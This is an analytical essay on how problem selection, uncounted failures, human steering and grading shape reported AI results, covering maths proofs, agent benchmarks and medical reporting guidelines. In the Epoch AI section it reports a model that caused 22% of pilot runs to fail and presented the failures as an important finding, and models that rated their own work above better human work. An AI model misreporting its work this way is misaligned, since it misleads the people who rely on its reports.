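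OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation by one of the company's models in the same month. Two successes so close together make it less likely that Anthropic's result was a lucky run, though they don't show how either company chose the problem.

Anthropic gives a fuller account of an earlier result, from August 2026, about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

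Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 helper agents, which wrote hundreds of programs and checked one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Two of the company's mathematicians then validated the proof, and another colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version.

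Sumner's choice of problem required no special insight, since the Riemann hypothesis is among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Claude itself found the related question on which it made progress. Sumner's encouragement contained no mathematics, but it kept the work going after 650 failures, when Claude doubted that it could make meaningful progress. A simple program could have sent the same messages on a schedule. They would count as more help if Sumner had sent them only when an idea looked promising, which readers can check in the detailed transcripts Anthropic published.

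Transcripts of a model's work are more informative than a phrase summarising it. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview worked semi-autonomously, with occasional human guidance, on an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. That guidance could be anything from encouragement to a suggestion to look for the hidden symmetry on which the attack depends.

A person's skill in steering a model is hard to measure. In November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who had validated the zeta result, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematical blogger Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the best person at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of his success is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power. An experiment could separate these by giving the same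 model, problems and computing budget to several mathematicians and to a program that only sends "keep going". If the program did as well as the mathematicians, their steering would have added little.

### Failures that nobody counts

A correct proof shows that a system can solve that problem, however many others it failed. To estimate its chance on the next problem, one also needs the number of problems it attempted:

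success rate = problems solved / problems attempted

In August 2026 OpenAI announced "a selection of ten results" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). If its model had tried 20 problems, the success rate would be 50%, and if it had tried 500, it would be 2%. The ten proofs would be equally valid in both cases. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that the model had tried around 500. A reader of the blog replied that OpenAI also had many unreleased results, in which case the model had solved more than ten problems.

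Repeated attempts at one problem create a similar uncertainty. A system with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer reports only that the system solved the problem, readers can't distinguish it from a system that succeeds on its first attempt 63% of the time. The two would differ greatly in cost, and in usefulness wherever checking an answer is slow.

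In September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The advisory group, known as AGMAI, is an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It asked mathematicians how AI companies should publish such results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies explain how they chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve.

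OpenAI did supply a total with its next release, on 6 October. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, treat each set as one problem and report that 63% of them were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The success rate depends on which of these count:

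| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published set of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |

Even the lowest of these rates is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open. But hundreds of solutions do not mean that the model can solve most of the problems it gets. The rates could be slightly too low if OpenAI held back some correct results.

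Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A longer list may contain harder problems, and each of the October results used far too little computing power to run the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. The drop therefore needn't mean that the model had become worse. A success rate applies only to the list of problems and the amount of computing power used to measure it.

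The choice of problems is less of a concern when somebody else has drawn up the list. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's results covered 90 of 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is a rate of 18% if the model attempted all 500, and higher if it attempted fewer. If each of the 90 corresponds to one set of results, the remaining 282 sets came from at least 3,500 other problems, a rate of at most 8%. The problems ranked as most important thus led to results more often, perhaps because importance is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is for a model, or because OpenAI put more effort into them.

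Counting the failures also raises the estimated cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking", which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted nearly 11 problems for every set of results, so if a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per result rises to between $1,000 and $11,000.

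*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This leaves little room for people to steer the agent while it works, though the prompt can still contain a promising approach or a list of relevant papers. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, so readers can't rule out such help for the others.

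Outsiders can't repeat the test either, because OpenAI hasn't released the model. AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined because, it said, these evaluations help it develop better tools for science. Until others can use the model, only OpenAI, which chose the problems, can count the failures. It could make its count more useful by fixing the list of problems in advance and publishing the outcome for each one. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem the model fails on, and later models could be tested on the same list.

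### Choosing which outputs to pursue

The number of failures matters less to a user who can easily discard them. Suppose a model writes a proof for each of 100 problems and ten are correct. If a company publishes only those ten, the model appears to readers to be always right. A mathematician who uses the model sees 100 proofs that may all look plausible, and has to find the ten correct ones. The share of correct proofs, 10%, is analogous to the positive predictive value of a medical test.

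Once a model has written its proofs in Lean, a computer can take over this part of the selection by rejecting the faulty ones without human help. By 10 October, 42% of OpenAI's published results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others, together under 5% of the 372, so its selection had removed most of the errors before publication.

A proof checker can't identify which correct results matter, and models are still weak at picking out key findings. OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has started to ask outside specialists to organise groups that work out what the results mean.

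Outside mathematics, checking a model's output usually requires an experiment, so somebody has to decide which outputs are worth testing. Suppose a model designs 1,000 proteins that should attach to a chosen target, and biologists pick the 100 most promising for laboratory tests. If 20 of those attach, the reported success rate is 20%. But if none of the other 900 would have attached, the rate among all the model's designs is 2%.

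The 20% is the joint result of the model and the biologists, so a laboratory without such biologists shouldn't expect to match it. To find out what the model contributes, researchers could test a random sample of its designs alongside the selected ones. They would also need to see how well the biologists do when choosing from a simpler program's designs.

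## Results when AI does whole jobs

Someone who wants to hand work to an AI system needs to know whether a colleague would accept the result. Several recent studies come close to testing this by giving a system an ordinary assignment, such as repairing a program, designing a chart or choosing a restaurant from a folder of emails, and judging the result roughly as people judge each other's work.

The results are mostly lower than benchmark scores, but not only because humans no longer prepare the tasks. Most of these studies also use different, possibly harder tasks or a stricter grading standard, and either could explain a low result instead.

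### Code that maintainers would accept

In a study published in March 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The tasks were the same, but the maintainers judged the code instead of the benchmark's hidden tests, which decide whether a fix works. They came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 tasks and five models. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

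The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% approval as the maximum score, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, approval averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These differences imply that the models passed the automatic tests on about 58% of tasks and would have won approval on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

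The adjustment depends heavily on those 47 human changes. With so few, the true approval rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the difference between about 15 and 29 points.

Some of the rejected code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke other code or didn't fix the fault. Maintainers can be fussy about style, so METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The results were very similar, which suggests that small objections don't explain most of the difference.

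The agents kept all the human help that SWE-bench provides, including the written issue and the prepared software environment. METR's 24 points therefore measure what the automatic grader misses, and any loss from removing that help would be separate.

METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the maintainer objects. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Some conditions favoured the agents, since METR removed their leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to penalise missing tests.

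METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that had failed the automatic tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where valid work had failed the tests. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, which is compatible with METR's result because one task in 27 is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 19%. If more valid work fails the tests than METR assumed, the 24-point difference is an overestimate.

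There is only weak evidence that the difference is growing. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from no trend. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, approval rose faster than the automatic score.

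### Assignments from Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The model has to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. People then grade the work by hand against a rubric, a list of what they would expect from an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean the group could safely hand the task over to the model.

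The group published two rounds of results within a month:

| Round | Model | Average share of the rubric met |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round, which covered six models. None of them met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. The verdict therefore depends partly on whether the models are compared with employees or contractors.

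A model could average 82% and still fail every task, just as an agent can get most steps right and still fail most jobs. Hong and colleagues also warn that a model's 65% may come from the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 received many examples of the group's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while the group's designer made a simple one. Models did better on coding and data analysis, where the assignment was clearly defined, than on work that required judgement.

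In the November round's research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. These weaknesses may stay hidden when people frame the question in advance, because the wording of a benchmark question often hints at where the important result lies, and an employee searching a set of data gets no such hint. Epoch AI didn't run the same tasks with this framing, so its results don't measure how much the framing would have helped.

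Benchmarks predicted the October results better than the November ones. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the group's index, which combines many benchmarks. The two models tied on the group's own work. Their successors were again nearly level on the index but 17 points apart on the work.

The choice of tasks also affects these averages. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the group removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. Removing a solved task keeps a test useful for spotting weaknesses, but it lowers the average and leaves the work that AI can already do underrepresented. If a model averaged 65% across five equally weighted tasks and scored 100% on a sixth, leaving out the sixth would reduce its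 overall score from 71% to 65%.

### Everyday requests in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers personal errands. The team grouped more than 10 million requests that people had made to AI assistants, and developers built 100 tasks from common kinds of request. The instructions are short, with a median of 43 words. The agent has to find what it needs among emails, receipts, spreadsheets and saved web pages, with a median of 188 files per task. Some of the files are out of date, and some emails are phishing attempts. Nobody picks out the relevant files for the agent, a step that raised one system's score by almost 19 points in *KramaBench*.

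The researchers tested 12 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each task at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8%.

One task asks the agent to find a restaurant that a group of friends can all reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing has one bistro as open, but an email shows that somebody has hired it for that evening. Another restaurant has a table, but at its more distant branch. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files supporting the choice, which the request had asked for. Without that requirement, 91% of the attempts would have passed instead of 29%.

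Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, considers failing to name sources a real weakness, because finding a fact and carrying it through to the final answer are separate abilities. This argument is more convincing for an expense report, which somebody has to check, than for a dinner booking, where the host would still have had a suitable table. How often the failure occurs also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model. In eight of nine attempts in Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol failed solely because it didn't name its sources, but this happened in only one of nine attempts in OpenClaw, so the model was evidently able to name them.

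Other failures would cost users money. In a task about freight bills, 40% of the attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. An attempt passes ShellBench only if it meets every criterion, so these attempts get the same mark as one that chose the right restaurant but left out a file name. A pass rate of 62.5% therefore doesn't mean the other 37.5% of the work was useless.

Grading is another source of error. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When people checked its decisions on 278 individual criteria, they overturned 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. A single mistaken fail can cause an otherwise correct attempt to fail, so the true pass rates could be noticeably higher than reported. But mistaken passes inflate the reported rates, and nobody checked whole attempts in this way.

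The choice of tasks probably makes ShellBench harder than an ordinary day of requests. Most tasks contain a deliberate complication, and the reviewers considered difficulty when deciding which tasks to keep, partly by looking at trial runs of two of the tested models. The 62.5% result therefore comes from awkward requests, and an assistant may succeed more often on the simple ones that people also make. But four people also reviewed each task or its files to keep it realistic and fair, which probably made the benchmark easier by removing some requests that no agent could have carried out.

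### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index takes its assignments from freelance work. Human evaluators compare the system's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety, gives these results:

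| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best system when the index was released | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields. On that count, the best result has risen from 6 projects to 38. The three newest models also ran in better agent software than the earlier ones, so the rise may not be due to the models alone. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2, so the current figure may be higher.

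The rates would be higher if the index adjusted for human disagreement as METR did, because a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project either. If evaluators judged the second freelancer's work to be as good in 60% of cases, an adjustment like METR's would raise Fable 5's score from 15.8% to about 26%. That would still be low, but comparing the original score with 100% exaggerates how far Fable 5 is from a competent person.

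The same reader reports that 45.6% of the failures in the original results were work below a professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Better software could probably catch many of the incomplete or malformed results, for example by checking that every requested file exists and opens. A program that notices an ugly design would be much harder to write.

### How much of real work the tests cover

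All these studies and the benchmarks cover only a small part of what people do for a living. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government catalogue of 1,016 occupations. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to kinds of work and skills. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about 90% of them.

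The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get little attention even though people do most of their work on computers:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The benchmarks also concentrate on a few skills, mainly getting information and working with computers, and rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because test builders prefer work that they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. If so, the selection works much like spectrum bias in medicine. The tested jobs are more clearly defined than the others, and Epoch AI's results suggest that models do better on clearly defined work.

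However, counting tasks can exaggerate the imbalance, because a large benchmark that few people use counts for more than a small, influential one. Programming can also help with work in many other fields, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so coding tests are relevant to more than 7.6% of workers.

Some newer benchmarks cover more occupations. OpenAI's GDPval compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, about 4% of those in the catalogue. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI labs, describes its network as covering hundreds of professional fields, but one of its benchmarks, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from only banking, consulting and law. Mercor has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells the expertise that it describes as the bottleneck in automating work.

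Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the effects of AI are very uneven, so anyone tracking the best models should test them where AI will matter most rather than across the whole economy. Their benchmark, which the article promotes, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing leading models, but a high score wouldn't support a claim about office work in general.

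### Feedback, better settings and second attempts

The low results may reflect how researchers ran the models more than what the models could do with a little more support. METR suggests that better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems in its own study. An instruction to follow the project's conventions would take almost no effort to write and would work for every later task, so it would be part of the system rather than human help with a particular case.

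Koc and colleagues show how much reasoning effort and the choice of harness can affect results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort and 48.9% at its highest. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% in the harness Claude Code and 64.7% in Hermes. But the three leading models gained only 3 to 4 points from more effort, and no combination of model and harness averaged more than 65.3%.

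Allowing three attempts instead of one raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on ShellBench from 62.5% to 75.1%, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, the figure would be about 95%. The model therefore failed some tasks repeatedly, presumably for the same reason each time. A user would benefit from the extra attempts only by recognising which one succeeded. The model succeeded in all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks.

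Feedback could fix more failures than a blind retry, because the system learns what to change. In the tool-use tests by Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled its success rate when it could ask a simulated user for the missing details. Nobody has run METR's experiment with a second round of review, but maintainers' comments would probably have helped the AI fix many of the changes that failed only on style.

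Such feedback is human work, though. A maintainer who explains three times what is wrong with a change may spend more time than writing the fix would take. METR proposes measuring the total time that agents and people need to reach an acceptable change. If that total included the reviewer's time, the measure would credit models for responding well to criticism without ignoring the work of giving it.

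A model might review its own work in place of a person, but in Epoch AI's November results, the models preferred their own output to better human work. A reviewer with that preference would approve the cluttered chart.

### Inflated scores and underestimated progress

There is also evidence that AI is doing better at real work than these studies suggest. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval. Epoch AI thinks the benchmark misses something important, since AI's economic effects have remained modest. But companies need time to adopt a new tool and reorganise work around it, so modest effects so far are only weak evidence that the models can't do the work.

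In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most forecasters had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, were furthest off. AI experts came closer, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies passed that by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

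These findings concern how fast ability changes, so they are compatible with scores that overstate its level at a given moment. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 40% to 80% in a year, while the share of whole jobs that a colleague would accept rises from 5% to 30%. The score overstates the system's usefulness by 35 points at the start of the year and 50 at the end. But a forecaster who expected colleagues to accept 10% of jobs by the end of the year would still have badly underestimated progress.

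The Remote Labor Index shows the same combination in real data. The best automation rate has risen more than sixfold since the index was released, but the system that achieved it still falls short of the professional on 84% of projects.

Todd's evidence can't establish how fast AI is improving at whole jobs. Forecasters can be scored only on measured outcomes, such as benchmark results and revenue. A forecaster who correctly predicted a FrontierMath score would get full credit even if the score didn't reflect useful ability. Revenue is harder to inflate because customers have to pay, but they also pay for systems that produce rough drafts for a person to finish.

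Use of AI at work may also grow in jumps rather than in step with the scores. According to Hong and colleagues, work that meets 65% of the rubric still needs somebody to find and fix each mistake, so the employer can't hand over the task. Raising the score to 82% may save that person some time without removing the need for them. Once a model reliably meets the whole standard, the employer can hand over the task, as Epoch AI has begun to do with its basic charts. If many tasks are now close to that point, a small improvement could change far more jobs than the previous, larger one did.

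## What an evaluation should report about human curation

An employer deciding whether to give a task to a model needs to know how much human work contributed to its score. Medical researchers have had written rules for describing that work since 2020, but the checklists for general AI benchmarks mostly cover faulty tasks and unreliable graders.

### Reporting rules in medicine

A reporting guideline lists the facts that authors should include when they publish a study. CONSORT is the long-established guideline for randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, extended it to trials of AI. Their extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items, four of which concern human curation:

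| Item | What authors should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4a(ii) | "inclusion and exclusion criteria at the level of the input data" | A patient qualifies for the trial, but the scan is too poor for the software |
| 5(ii) | "how the input data were acquired and selected" | Researchers process the images before the software reads them |
| 5(iii) | how "poor-quality or unavailable input data were assessed and handled" | The patient's movement spoils a heart recording |
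| 5(iv) | any "human–AI interaction in the handling of the input data", and the expertise it requires | A doctor picks the video clips in which the software looks for polyps |

According to the explanations that accompany the items, authors should also report who judged the quality of the inputs, when and how they did it, how much data was missing, and what happened to the patients concerned. Where it matters, they should report the same information for the control group, because radiologists also find blurred scans harder to read.

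*Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* says that the criteria for inputs need their own item because they let readers distinguish systems that work only in ideal conditions from those robust enough for ordinary clinics. But no item in CONSORT-AI requires the score with and without the excluded inputs, so a trial can describe every exclusion without showing how much the exclusions raised the result.

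*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of medical studies. It says researchers should describe how they processed and checked the data, "provide reasons for omitting any data", and explain how they designed and selected their prompts. If they use patient records, they should also give the number of documents or patients at each stage. One item covers how people should handle poor-quality inputs once the model is in use, but researchers can satisfy it without reporting how the model scored on such inputs.

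Unlike those two guidelines, STARD-AI is specific to studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as the Danish retinal study. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* dates it to September 2025. Its planners had argued in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* that readers could not easily judge such studies or compare their results without AI-specific rules.

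Advice on building test sets sometimes calls for more curation. In *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) say that radiology benchmarks should keep the natural disease rate when the aim is to show real-world performance, and that their builders should describe all image processing and share the code. They also say that the images must be free of flaws that make them useless for diagnosis. Removing ungradable images raised the measured sensitivity in the Danish study, so a benchmark builder who follows this advice should report how many images were removed and what a clinic would do with those patients.

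### How often medical studies follow the rules

Two reviews of compliance with CONSORT-AI reached very different results. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials of many kinds of AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports on generative AI, nearly all of them about language models.

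| What authors should report | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the input data | 74% | 4% |
| How people acquired and selected the inputs | 97% | 12% |
| How people handled poor or missing inputs | 63% | 0% |
| Human handling of the inputs, and the expertise required | 97% | 34% |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply to the trial. Ko and colleagues excluded such cases and counted an item as met only if the report answered every question they had derived from the guideline for that item. The item on poor inputs had eight questions. When they gave partial credit, the average rose to 46% for the selection of inputs and 69% for human handling, but only to 5% for poor inputs. Strict scoring therefore doesn't explain the omission of poor inputs from reports.

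Many of the older trials also tested a different kind of system, software that reads images, whereas a language model usually receives text that somebody writes during the trial. Ko and colleagues argue that the items on inputs fit language models badly, because researchers can check a scan's resolution in advance but can't do the same for a patient's typed question. This excuses some of the missing detail about inputs, but a typed message can be a poor input too, just as a blurred scan can. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, users' first messages often left out information that the model needed. A trial could count such messages and report how often the model asked for the missing information.

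Users who are not clinicians probably need the most guidance on what to type, but few trials describe the guidance they gave. Only one of 14 reports on mental health support fully described how people handled the inputs, compared with seven of 12 reports on clinical documentation.

In the newer review, authors who cited CONSORT-AI reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the others. They did better on human handling of the inputs, but not on input selection or poor-quality inputs. Careful authors may simply be more likely to use a guideline, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if journals required it. When Martindale and colleagues checked, only two of the 52 journals in their review required it.

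Reports also omit details of the prompts and the number of attempts. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology studies. Only 41% gave the full prompts, 23% reported how many times they had queried the model, and 19% compared it with people. The share with full prompts fell from 52% to 30% after the TRIPOD-LLM guideline first appeared online in July 2024, but many authors had probably finished their work before they could have read it, since the review ended that December. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of kidney medicine studies, likewise found that studies often described their data incompletely and that many did not report how they had prompted the model.

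### Construct validity

Outside medicine, researchers discuss much of this problem as construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes intelligence as its example. A model that does well on an intelligence benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be meaningless or misleading.

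The review covers 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that benchmark builders may overlook weak links between their tasks and the ability those tasks are supposed to measure, and the resulting scores can misdirect research and policy. It calls for reporting standards and includes a checklist for benchmark builders.

A test's construct validity depends on the claim it is used to support. A test on vignettes can support a claim about how well a model handles complete files, but not about how well it handles patients who walk into a clinic. A developer can therefore keep all the curation as long as the published conclusion is limited to cases curated in the same way.

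In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators write down such assumptions in an "evaluation contract". The contract states the ability claimed, the outcome measured, the number of opportunities to fail, the conditions of use, how the data arose and what the system is compared with.

California published counts of disengagements for self-driving cars, which are occasions in road tests when automated driving stopped and a person had to take over. Companies chose their own routes and vehicles, so a low rate could reflect easy roads, much as a high diagnostic score can reflect patients who were easy to diagnose. Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven, which makes a count of crashes as hard to interpret as a count of solved mathematics problems without the number attempted.

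### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* provides a three-part checklist for tests of agents. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it has solved the task. The third covers reporting. The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found faults in task validity in seven, faults in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten.

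Some of the faults were severe. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer service test, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by doing nothing. In OSWorld, a computer use test, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score in the browser section by 28 points.

The rule on task validity could in principle catch excessive human help. If written steps let an agent pass without being able to plan, the task no longer tests planning. But the individual checks cover shortcuts, impossible tasks and bad graders. None covers who prepared the input, what they added, or how agents would score without those additions.

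Two of the checks even call for more curation. Builders should state the correct versions of software tools in the prompt and freeze the test environment rather than rely on live websites. Both steps make results easier to reproduce. But the agent no longer has to work out which version it needs or cope with a website that has changed, so builders should report them as human steps.

The checklist asks builders to estimate the effect of flaws they couldn't remove, which is the closest it comes to a matched comparison. Builders could treat unrealistic help as one of those flaws. NIST uses blind test data to prevent leaked answers, but this doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic help, because somebody still chose and prepared the hidden cases.

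### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Checking tasks by hand is slow, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent checked each task's instructions, software environment and grading rules for faults. It examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported that 25.7% had major faults, meaning faults that should make a task unsolvable. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding and 41.5% in medicine.

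These rates are rough. An earlier version of the auditor found 63% to 83% of the listed faults in three benchmarks, but only 41% to 58% of its own reports closely matched a listed fault. The lists were incomplete, so some of the other reports were also correct. If half the flagged tasks in the large audit had major faults, the share of tasks with major faults would be about 13%, plus any the auditor missed.

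The audit agent flags instructions that are missing information, ambiguous or misleading, but it has no category for instructions that give too much away. It could therefore flag a short request like those people send to coding agents, yet pass a finished vignette. If builders respond to every flag by adding details, grading will become fairer, but the benchmark will be less like ordinary use.

This problem may be worst in medicine, where a missing test result can be a fault in the question or a normal part of the job. An auditor could ask whether a doctor in the same position would have had the result. The auditor could also flag any fact in the prompt that the intended user wouldn't know.

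The medical guidelines therefore ask most directly about human curation, while the tools for general benchmarks mainly look for faults:

| | Asks what people dropped | Asks who prepared the input | Asks for scores without the preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Yes | Yes, with their expertise | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Yes | Partly, through prompts and data processing | No |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | No | No | Only for the effect of known flaws |
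| Automated audit | No | No | No |

### A short report form

The form below is assembled here from these sources, with additions where they leave a gap. No standards body has adopted it.

| Box | What the evaluator writes | Where the question comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ability claimed, and what the intended user will give the system | Evaluation contract, CONSORT-AI |
| Cases | How many people considered, how many they dropped, and why | CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD-LLM |
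| Human steps | Each step, who did it and how long it took | CONSORT-AI, except for the time |
| Information added | Facts, hints, file names or instructions that the user wouldn't supply | TRIPOD-LLM for prompts; otherwise new |
| Help during the run | Every hint, correction and restart | CONSORT-AI for handling inputs; otherwise new |
| Scores | Results on the same cases with and without each major step | New |
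| Human comparators | Whether they had the same cases, information and tools | CONSORT-AI for poor inputs; otherwise new |
| Runs | Attempts per case, and whether failed runs count as wrong | Radiology review for attempts; otherwise new |

The scores are the most useful entry and usually the most expensive to produce. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, about two thirds of the models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro depended on the added requirements and interface names. Readers couldn't have learned this from even a complete description of the additions.

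Evaluators can limit separate scores to the curation steps that the intended user would be unable or unwilling to do, and describe the others in a sentence.

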